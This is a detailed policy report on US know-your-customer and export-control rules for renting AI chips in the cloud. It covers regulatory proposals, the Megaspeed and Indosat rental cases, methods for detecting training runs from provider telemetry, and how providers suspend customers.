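Suppose AWS operates the 1,000 H100s near Johor Bahru, the 2024 proposal is in force, and the Malaysian firm applies to AWS directly. AWS would have to follow a written customer identification programme suited to its size and the risks of its products. It would collect the firm's name, address, place of registration, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and the names of its beneficial owners. It would also record the IP addresses from which the firm used the account.

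AWS would then have to verify what the firm had told it. It might compare the application with an extract from the Malaysian company register, examine an owner's passport or consult a commercial database. It would have to form a reasonable belief that it knew the customer's true identity. The programme would also have to set out when AWS would refuse an account, restrict it during the check or close it if verification failed.

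The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Finding this person often means tracing ownership through several companies. Someone who owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 40 per cent of the customer has an indirect stake of 24 per cent, just below the threshold. That person may still control the customer by choosing its directors through the holding company, which cannot be seen from the percentages alone.

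Export controls depend instead on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. A company run from Singapore and wholly owned by a Chinese citizen living there has a Chinese beneficial owner but not a Chinese headquarters. A listed Shanghai group may have no individual shareholder above 25 per cent, but its Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese because the group is headquartered in Shanghai. A provider could complete the 2024 check on that subsidiary and still not know whether the remote access rule required a licence.

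After establishing the names, a provider compares them with government lists. The best known in export control is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive specified American goods. This screening is cheap and largely automatic, but it finds only companies that officials have already listed, so it will miss a new subsidiary.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to address this in September 2025 by expanding the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. It also treated a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a red flag that a seller must resolve, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025). BIS acknowledged that ownership data are hard to obtain in some jurisdictions, but warned exporters that they could still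 be liable for illegal transactions. Two months later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the expansion until 9 November 2026, unless BIS prolonged the suspension.

### What the government would have learned

Under the proposal, the provider would have kept most customer records and would not routinely have handed the file on the Malaysian firm to the Commerce Department. Each year it would have certified to the department that its identification programme was in place and up to date, and described how it verified foreign customers.

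The Commerce Department's proposal would have required cloud providers to report transactions with foreigners that "could result in the training of a large AI model" useful for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). At a minimum, providers would have had to identify the foreign customer and disclose the existence of the training run. The proposal also called for the estimated number of operations and the expected dates.

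BIS left the technical definition of such a model to the Commerce Secretary. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the wording could have covered every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose. Until the Secretary decided, the provisional definition in Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in one data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 16-bit precision, a cluster that fast needs about 101,000 H100s. The Malaysian firm's 1,000 H100s would not have led to a report under those conditions, even though they are enough to train a serious model.

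The proposal also included "special measures" against hacking. After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying it to others who did. If many people in one country were doing this, the Secretary could have extended the order to customers there. A Shanghai company's training of an ordinary chatbot would not have been grounds for either measure.

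### Who answers for a reseller

If the Malaysian firm rents through the reseller in Kuala Lumpur, AWS sees the reseller's account and payments. The United States has no direct authority over the reseller, so the proposal would have required AWS to ensure that the reseller ran its own identification programme, to give BIS a copy on request, and to end the relationship if the reseller did not comply. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes these duties as significant for both American providers and their foreign resellers.

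This arrangement gives AWS a reason to require identity checks in its reseller contracts and to audit them. But it still leaves the most important step, contact with the real customer, to a reseller that earns money from the sale and may never deal with an American official.

The proposal also defined a foreign reseller as someone who uses an account at a US provider to supply others. If the Kuala Lumpur company sold capacity to a second reseller in Jakarta, the Jakarta company would have no account at AWS. On a literal reading, the Kuala Lumpur company would have to identify the Jakarta company as its customer, but the Jakarta company would not have to identify its own customers.

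### Checks attached to chip licences

The Trump administration has attached identity checks to particular sales and agreements instead of setting a general rule for cloud providers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the administration has in practice applied many of the know-your-customer (KYC) requirements planned in the AI Diffusion Rule, one country or case at a time. For example, when it announced an authorisation for certain Middle Eastern countries, it said licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

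The most detailed conditions in force are in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). An exporter must meet them to get case-by-case review of a sale to China or Macau. Otherwise, BIS reviews the licence application under a presumption of denial.

An American server maker that wants to send H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai must obtain a description of the cloud company's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS, along with a list of the remote users who are in China or another listed country or have a parent company there. That list would probably include almost all of the cloud company's customers.

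A Chinese customer can appear on this list and still use the chips. The exporter must confirm that no one involved is a military or military-intelligence user, part of a weapons programme, or subject to certain other restrictions, including the Entity List. So a Chinese online shop could be an acceptable customer, but a military research institute could not.

If the cloud company rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify what happens to the models trained on them. The cloud company and its customers may not transfer the weights to an end user not disclosed in the licence application unless BIS authorises it. They also may not give a prohibited user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. A developer would struggle to meet these conditions if it released a model openly, because it could not list everyone who would download the weights.

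The list of users goes out of date as customers come and go, and the exporter gets most of the information in it from the cloud company. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications, but American officials cannot freely inspect a data centre in Shanghai. Their main sanction would be to withhold the next licence, which matters most to a company that still needs American chips.

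The remote access rule of November 2026 has a wider geographical reach. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the seller must check for any stake or control that someone in a D:5 country or Macau holds in a customer, directly or through other companies. The seller therefore has to investigate more than the fact that triggers the licence requirement. A 10 per cent stake held by a Chinese investor is relevant to the check, but it does not by itself make a Malaysian company a subsidiary of a Chinese group.

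Crowell & Moring had already advised chip exporters in June 2026 to trace the ultimate beneficial ownership of every customer, wherever it operates. The new rule extends this tracing from chip buyers to the companies that will rent the chips. Operators relying on the exemption for commercial recommender systems must also meet reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

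| | 2024 proposal | January 2026 chip rule | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Apparently never made final | In force | In force |
| Who checks | US IaaS providers and their foreign resellers | The exporter and the company receiving the chips in China or Macau | Chip exporters and data centres |
| Who is checked | Foreign customers and their beneficial owners | Remote users of the chips | Customers and their direct or indirect owners |
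| Main concern | Hackers, and foreigners training large models | Military users, weapons programmes and restricted parties | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau |
| What BIS receives | Annual certifications and reports of large training runs | A description of KYC procedures and a list of certain remote users | Licence applications above the threshold |

The 2024 proposal would have covered a company from Shanghai renting H100s from AWS in Virginia, but the 2026 rules do not. AWS needs no export licence for that rental, so neither licensing rule requires it to identify the customer. AWS still has reason to screen customers against sanctions lists, but this is narrower than establishing who owns them. In a letter of 12 November 2026, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to address a related gap involving the American subsidiaries of Chinese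 companies.

### The Megaspeed affair

In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. American investigators suspect that some of the Nvidia chips it bought went to China. Megaspeed is also "suspected of selling remote access to U.S. AI chips to Chinese companies", according to a photo caption published with *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

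The most reliable account of the investigation is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia placed the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed to check how it was using the chips and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

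The two departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but did not say that Megaspeed had broken the law. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says that the Commerce Department had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026. The joint statement mentions 17 defendants charged in six other investigations, but those cases concern smuggling chips, not renting them.

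A headline displayed with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleges that longstanding ties between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. The official statement does not confirm the sales figure or the alleged ties, and it does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted its products.

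House Democrats suspect that officials mishandled the case. They asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to provide records by 1 December on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department.

Megaspeed is suspected of sending chips to China without a licence. If it did, the seller's inquiries into where the chips would go did not prevent it. A list of cloud customers would not have helped much, because the company could have had genuine customers and still shipped other chips to China. Inspectors would have had to count the machines and compare their serial numbers with the sales records.

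If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, this was generally lawful before November 2026. Megaspeed may have known exactly who its customers were. American law imposed no general duty to identify them or report them to BIS, so renting to a Chinese company would not by itself show that a check had failed.

Ownership is a third possible problem. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, sales of advanced chips to it would have needed a licence since November 2023, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia. Nvidia has described Megaspeed as owned and operated outside China. Megaspeed was reportedly once part of a Chinese group, which gave a seller good reason to look further but does not prove who owned the company afterwards.

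Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), about two years after the investigation began. Officials may have good reasons not to list a company while a criminal inquiry is under way, but in that time a seller that checked only the list would have treated Megaspeed like any other customer.

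### Rentals in Indonesia and Malaysia

In other cases the reporting is clearer about who used the chips. In one, described by the Wall Street Journal in November 2025, Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Aivres sold 32 server racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The racks went to a data centre in Jakarta, and Indosat's customer for them was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

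Each rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for a total of 2,304 GPUs with a combined score of about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold in the remote access rule. Indosat could lawfully rent chips to a Shanghai company at the time, so nobody had to hide INF Tech's identity. A perfect KYC check would have identified INF Tech but not prevented the rental. Under the new rule, Indosat would need a licence to continue the service after February 2027, unless the use qualified for an exemption.

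The Wall Street Journal had reported a less open arrangement in June 2025, in which engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases of hard drives containing training data and trained their models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors began to examine end users more closely, the Malaysian data centre asked it to rent through a Malaysian company instead. The Chinese company set one up with local directors and an offshore parent.

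If each server held eight H100s, a common number, the company was using 2,400 chips, about three times what the new rule allows without a licence. A basic check would have found a real Malaysian company with Malaysian directors. Tracing the company to China would have required identifying the owners of its offshore parent.

The data centre's operator did not need that check, since it already knew who the customer was and had proposed the new company itself. That information did not reach the chip's seller or BIS. Under the remote access rule, such an operator would have knowledge of the Chinese parent, whatever name was on the contract, but BIS would still have to find out what the operator knew.

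### Cost, privacy and competition

Many of the comments BIS received in 2021 were about cost. A small provider with thousands of foreign customers might earn a few dollars a month from each, and checking a passport or tracing an owner could cost more than the account brings in. The provider must also learn something about its American customers to tell which customers are foreign. BIS accepted that some providers would face compliance costs and proposed to scale the duties to each provider's size and risk. It also offered exemptions to providers with good security practices, although some commenters objected that exemptions would defeat the purpose.

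Investigating only customers above a size threshold solves much of this problem for AI. Under the remote access rule, a customer can rent up to 757 H100s without a licence. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting that many for a year costs about $13.3 million, and a $20,000 background investigation would add about 0.15 per cent. Customers of this size usually negotiate contracts with sales staff anyway, and those who rent a few chips for a weekend would not need to be investigated.

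Hackers can do serious harm with one cheap server, so the 2024 proposal could not limit its identity checks to customers who use a lot of computing power. It covered both hacking, which involves many small accounts, and AI development, which involves a few very large ones. A rule written only for AI developers would need far fewer checks, and each could be much more thorough.

In its cost estimate for the January 2026 rule, BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to submit a form, but not to find the ultimate parents of a cloud company's customers. The exporter and the cloud company bear the cost of that search.

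Another objection is privacy. A provider that keeps identity documents, payment details and internet addresses is an attractive target for thieves, and foreign customers may fear that the American government will see these records. Order 13984 required limits on third-party access to them, and the proposal would have left most of them with the provider. BIS also tried to fit its demands within the exemptions in European privacy law, though that would not reassure every customer. A threshold also reduces the privacy risk, because the provider doesn't collect extra documents from small users.

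Some commenters warned that customers would move to foreign providers. This was a serious weakness of the 2024 proposal because its duties applied to American providers. A customer that disliked AWS's questions could rent the same Nvidia chips from a Singapore company. The remote access rule reduces this incentive because it applies to the Singapore company too. Customers can still look for a provider that uses chips outside American control, or one that asks few questions.

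A determined customer can create a new company to get around an identity check, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Registering a company costs very little compared with a $13 million contract, and local directors can make it look independent. Some commenters on Order 13984 thought skilled attackers would evade any identity check for this reason.

For large rentals, a provider can check more than the customer's registration papers. For example, a company founded last month, with two employees and no product, has little obvious use for 757 H100s. The provider can ask where the money comes from, who negotiated the contract and whose engineers will use the machines, and repeat these questions when ownership changes. A customer can invent answers, but it has to keep them consistent for as long as it uses the chips. Somebody would have to compare providers' records to catch a customer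 that divides its rentals among several of them. Neither the 2024 identity programme nor an ordinary check on a single account would do this.

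## What a provider can observe of a customer's workload

A provider that has traced its customer to Shanghai still does not know what the customer is doing with the chips, and some rules depend on that. Applying a reporting threshold such as the Biden order's requires counting operations, and the remote access rule's exemption for recommender systems depends on the customer's purpose.

### Billing records, measurements and contents

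The Singapore company that operates the 1,000 H100s near Johor Bahru knows from its billing system the type and number of chips the reseller's account has, and for how many hours it has them. Heim and colleagues think customers would find these figures extremely hard or impossible to alter. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

The provider can also record each server's power draw, the traffic between servers, and how busy each chip's cores and memory are, all without opening the customer's files. Six providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 indicated that the industry often collects such data already to improve its services. A customer can change some of these readings by changing how its software runs, but this will probably slow its work.

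The provider owns the disks that hold a customer's code, training data and model, but its terms of service generally bar it from looking at them without permission unless it has to do so to keep the cluster working or obey a legal order. Without looking, it cannot tell whether the customer is training a model on gene sequences or film reviews, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

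A provider that collects only technical readings may still learn things its customers consider confidential. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

### Estimating training compute

A provider can estimate the size of a training run with one multiplication:

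training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation here means the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the workload achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Nvidia's basic monitoring software uses the name "GPU utilisation" for a different figure, the share of time in which the chip was doing anything. A chip can show 100 per cent on that measure while doing arithmetic at 30 per cent of its peak speed.

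A developer who wants to perform 10²⁶ operations on H100s, using 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation, needs about 70 million chip-hours, or some 29,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second, so at that utilisation it performs about 396 trillion a second, or 1.42 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The chip-hours needed vary considerably with utilisation and number format. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, for example.

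| Number format | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 94 million | 39,000 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | 29,200 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 56 million | 23,400 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 47 million | 19,500 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | 14,600 |
| 8-bit | 50% | 28 million | 11,700 |

The provider knows exactly how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, but its bills don't show the utilisation or the number format. Any estimate of the total operations also depends on the peak speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, which implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second per chip. If the peak were 989.5 trillion, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

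A developer can also calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per token (a fragment of a word) for each active parameter (a learned number the model uses to process that token). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider that knew only DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours, and assumed 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, would have estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴. This estimate is about 20 per cent too high, but accurate enough to show that the run was far below 10²⁶.

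A provider can rule out most customers from their rented hours alone. Even with 8-bit numbers and 100 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take 14 million H100-hours, so a customer that has rented fewer cannot have reached the threshold on that provider's machines.

Heim and colleagues call an estimate based on chips and hours "theoretical" and one based on measurements of the running machines "empirical". Chips have performance counters that record, for example, how many instructions they execute. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the amount of arithmetic. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier test in which H100 servers drew at most 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18 per cent less than their rated maximum. Their power use also changed significantly with the number of examples they processed at once.

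Even a perfect count of chip-hours is only a total for everything the customer ran. Seventy million chip-hours might go into one very large model, twenty smaller ones, or a year of answering users' questions. A rule about large training runs therefore also requires a way to recognise training.

The remote access rule's threshold avoids these problems because it depends only on the chips' rated speed, not on whether the customer is training or running models.

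### How training differs from inference

Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer questions. It uses a forward pass, which calculates an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and an optimiser step, which adjusts the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference.

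In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate, exchange results and update the model together, repeating this cycle for weeks. Their power draw and network traffic therefore rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Once the training data is in place, the cluster exchanges little data with the internet.

Inference demand usually follows user activity, so it may peak in the afternoon and drop at night. Questions and answers flow constantly between the cluster and the outside world, and each copy of the model can work separately from the others. A chip also behaves differently while it processes a question than while it generates the answer one token at a time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* summarises earlier measurements in cloud data centres, where power draw in training came within about 3 per cent of the maximum because the chips peaked together, while inference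 left about 21 per cent unused.

These patterns are harder to recognise from a single electricity meter for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) represents the power that AI workloads draw through such a meter as a sum:

P(t) = P_main(t) + Σ P_small(t) + Σ P_fine-tuning(t)

The terms stand for one dominant training run, several smaller runs, and several fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models. A detector has to distinguish this total from the total the same data centre would produce if inference replaced the dominant run. The smaller runs make this difficult because their rhythms fall in the same range as the dominant run's. The Singapore company can avoid much of the problem by measuring each server separately, but the Malaysian property company that owns the building may have only the meter.

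### Experiments in recognising training

When Heim and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the best evidence came from research clusters. One 2022 study distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would apply to commercial clouds, because researchers had mostly run the sample workloads themselves, on few types of hardware.

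Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range in 2026. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They recorded nine basic readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Nvidia's GPUs supply these readings without slowing down.

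They then divided the recordings into 30-second windows and trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to decide whether each window showed training. The classifier was a random forest, which combined the outputs of 400 decision trees. They tested it on runs it had not learned from. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, correctly identified 98.9 per cent of the training, and misclassified 3.06 per cent of the other work as training.

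More detailed readings may not be practical in a working cloud. Rahman and Tajdari point to a system called WAVE, which identifies families of inference workloads from 24 detailed counters with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. Its measurements add 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours.

Nearly half of Rahman and Tajdari's training runs were attempts to make training look like something else. The classifier did worse on disguises it had not been trained on, especially when their designer knew how it worked, and it improved after training on examples of them. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to disguise than training on one, partly because of the traffic between the chips. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the biggest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs tens of thousands.

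All nine readings come from the GPU itself, so whoever controls the machine's software might falsify them. An ordinary cloud customer does not have that control, but a company that operates its own data centre does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity supply of a single H200 instead. Their method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.955 out of 1 across the three categories. The optimiser step in training was especially easy to recognise.

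### False alarms among thousands of customers

Suppose a provider uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to make one decision about each of 5,000 customers, ten of whom are training models without reporting it as the law requires, while the others train nothing. At the measured error rates, it would catch about ten offenders and wrongly flag 153 other customers, so about 94 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting a customer to a regulator.

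However, the 3.06 per cent appears to be a rate per 30-second window, not per customer. There are 2,880 such windows in a day, so a GPU that never trains anything would produce about 88 false readings daily. A provider would have to combine the readings, for example by investigating only when most windows over several hours look like training. This would remove nearly all false alarms if the errors occurred at random, but they probably do not, because a scientific simulation that resembles training in one window will still resemble it hours later.

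The classifier calculates a probability that a window shows training, and the provider can also adjust how high that probability must be to prompt an investigation. A regulator looking for secret runs might investigate at a low probability and accept more false alarms, while a provider that does not want to offend its customers would require a higher probability.

Checking only large customers reduces false alarms much more. If 40 of the 5,000 customers rent enough chips to train a model of concern, an error rate of 3.06 per cent per customer produces about one false alarm, and the provider can ask that customer what it is doing. Heim and colleagues recommend limiting checks this way. They also suggest that providers collect large customers' own descriptions of their workloads, compare these with the measurements, and follow up where the classifier's result is uncertain.

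*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) develops the idea of checking a workload against the customer's declaration. It compares a conventional classifier, which learns from labelled examples of AI training, with a detector that is given no examples of it. Both use five-second recordings of the electric current supplied to a GPU. Checking a declaration is a narrower task than identifying any possible workload. If a customer has declared that it runs a chatbot, the provider only needs to notice when the current no longer looks like a chatbot's. An innocent software change could also cause an alarm, so customers would have to keep their declarations up to date.

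### Divided jobs, leased clusters and mixed workloads

A provider can measure only what happens on its own machines. If a developer trains a model for 25 days with each of four providers in turn, none of them records more than a quarter of the operations. In the example above, each would still see a customer using about 29,000 H100s, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of computation as well as the total. If the developer used all four at once, each would host about 7,300 chips for 100 days and might see unusual traffic to outside clusters. Combining the four providers' records would show the size of the run only if each provider had recognised its own part as training.

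Some customers lease a whole cluster and run it themselves. The owner of the machines may then have no access to readings from individual chips, and may know little more than the number of servers, the length of the lease and the electricity use. If the 1,000 H100s near Johor Bahru sat in 125 servers of eight chips each, the servers would draw about one megawatt at the 8.4 kilowatts per server measured in training. The owner could tell from this that the machines were busy, but would find it much harder to tell what they were running.

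The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to improve models' reasoning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Writing the answers is inference, even though it is part of training. If the model writes *k* tokens for every token it learns from, inference accounts for *k*/(*k* + 3) of the arithmetic, because learning from a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating one. That is 25 per cent if the model learns from everything it writes, and 77 per cent if it learns from a tenth of it.

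If a training job spends most of its time generating answers that are fed back into the model, a classifier could label every 30-second window correctly and still label the job as mostly inference. A regulator would have to decide whether the computing used to generate those answers counts toward a training threshold, and the provider would have to know that the answers were used for training.

Fine-tuning poses a different problem because it can change a model's behavior with far less computation than the original training needed. A company can download an open model and adapt it on a cluster too small to attract attention. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation for each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that these practices may make the distinction between training and inference an unreliable basis for rules.

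### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it, so that the machine's operator cannot read it, even with full control of the rest of the server. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but the server normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. A chip with a trusted execution environment, such as the H100, decrypts the data inside a protected area and encrypts it again before it leaves. The customer decides who gets the keys.

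Providers sell this service on the promise that they cannot see customers' code or data, and a bank or hospital may put its data in the cloud only on that condition. If a government required providers to inspect customers' code, they could comply only by withdrawing the service or weakening it for everyone, because they designed it to prevent such inspection.

Confidential mode does not affect billing records, the electricity supply or the volume of traffic. A provider can still count the chips and may still recognise a large training run from its power draw. It loses some finer measurements, though. An H100 in confidential mode switches off its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is processing.

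The same hardware might let a customer prove a fact about its workload, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. Such proofs depend on attestation, a signed statement from the chip. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use.

### Rules about totals and rules about purpose

The case for observing only totals and technical readings is that providers already have most of them, customers can't easily fake them, and a regulator can check them against invoices and electricity bills. Most customers would notice no difference. A provider could also promise both a hospital in Munich and a software company in Kuala Lumpur that it never opens their files.

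Totals are enough to apply the 12 million TPP threshold to a known customer, but not to apply the exemption for commercial recommender systems. Suppose a Shanghai company with a popular video app rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and tells the operator it will use them to choose which videos its users see. Recommender systems also need training, so even a perfect classifier for detecting training would not show whether this is true. Many newer recommenders also use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the two kinds of workload may look alike from outside.

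The operator can still look for inconsistencies, though its measurements can cast doubt on the customer's account more easily than they can confirm it. A system that serves an app should exchange data with it all day and be busiest when people are watching videos. If all 5,000 chips instead run in a steady rhythm for two months with almost no outside traffic, the operator has good reason to ask questions. If traffic does rise and fall with the app's use, the chips could be either choosing videos or running a chatbot inside the same app.

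No measurement can establish whether a recommender system is commercial, since the same software could select advertisements for a shop or propaganda for an army. Even reading the code might not be enough, because the answer depends on who uses the results and why. A provider is more likely to learn that from contracts, correspondence and interviews. Microsoft similarly relied on its own business records in 2025 when it reviewed an Israeli military intelligence unit's use of Azure without opening the unit's files.

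BIS could make the exemption easier to enforce by limiting how many chips a company may use under it, because an operator could check compliance from its billing records. But the limit would also restrict large video apps and online shops that BIS does not regard as a threat, and a company under the limit could still use the chips for purposes the exemption does not cover.

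## Suspending a customer's service

The technical step of cutting off a customer may take only minutes. It can take much longer to establish whether the law or the contract calls for a suspension and which accounts it covers. Afterwards, the customer may challenge the suspension in court or move to another provider.

### Legal grounds and the decision inside the company

Sanctions are the simplest ground to apply. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organisations that American companies may not do business with. A provider only has to match a name on the list with a name in its customer records, and it needs no evidence of what the customer did. OFAC can issue a general licence that permits certain kinds of transaction with a listed party.

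An export-control order can concern a customer who is not on any list. BIS can notify a company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, does not publish them, and often follows them with public restrictions.

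A condition in a chip licence works more slowly. An operator that keeps serving a forbidden user risks losing its next delivery of chips, and the remote access rule's 90-day deadline puts similar pressure on existing rentals. A court can also order a suspension, usually after hearing some evidence. A provider can also suspend a customer without any government involvement if the customer has broken its terms of service.

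Suppose AWS runs the 1,000 H100s near Johor Bahru, and BIS sends it a letter saying it needs a licence to keep serving the Malaysian software firm. AWS's lawyers would have to work out whether the letter covers the firm's stored files as well as its machines, and whether the firm has a second account through the reseller in Kuala Lumpur. AWS could ask BIS for clarification or apply for a licence, but it would have to stop the service while it waited.

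A cautious company will tend to suspend more service than the order requires. Suspending too little may expose it to heavy penalties from its own government, whereas suspending too much exposes it to a complaint from one customer, whose contract may well allow suspension for legal reasons.

A customer's remedies depend on the legal ground for the suspension. It can sue the provider for breach of contract and ask for a temporary order restoring the service. If it is under sanctions, it can petition OFAC to remove it from the list. An export-control order is harder to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such orders from the usual procedure, and the customer may never see the letter that caused its suspension.

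### What the provider can switch off

A training job that has already started may continue for days after the provider closes the customer's login, so the provider must also shut down the machines. It can do this for the whole account, for one region or for one type of chip. It can also reduce the customer's quota, the number of machines the account may use, to zero.

Stopping the machines destroys little of a training run, because developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume. If the provider leaves the storage open, the customer can download the latest checkpoint and continue elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a copy at 8 bits per parameter takes up 671 gigabytes and can be downloaded over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about nine minutes. A full checkpoint, which includes the optimiser's records, might be ten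 times larger and take an hour and a half. A government that wants to stop a model from being finished would have to freeze the files too, which would deprive the customer of data it may be entitled to.

Software on the customer's own computers is harder to switch off. The provider can cancel licences or withhold updates and technical support, but programs that do not need to contact the provider may keep running. The customer is then affected gradually, over weeks or months, as security flaws go unrepaired. A customer who leases a whole cluster and administers it alone is also harder to cut off, although the cluster's owner can still disconnect the network or the electricity.

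### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

On 6 February 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14203 imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a court in The Hague that tries people for war crimes and other serious offences. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

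Microsoft has disputed this report. In an early denial, the company argued that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in contact with the ICC since February, throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated to journalists that the company had not stopped or suspended those services, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

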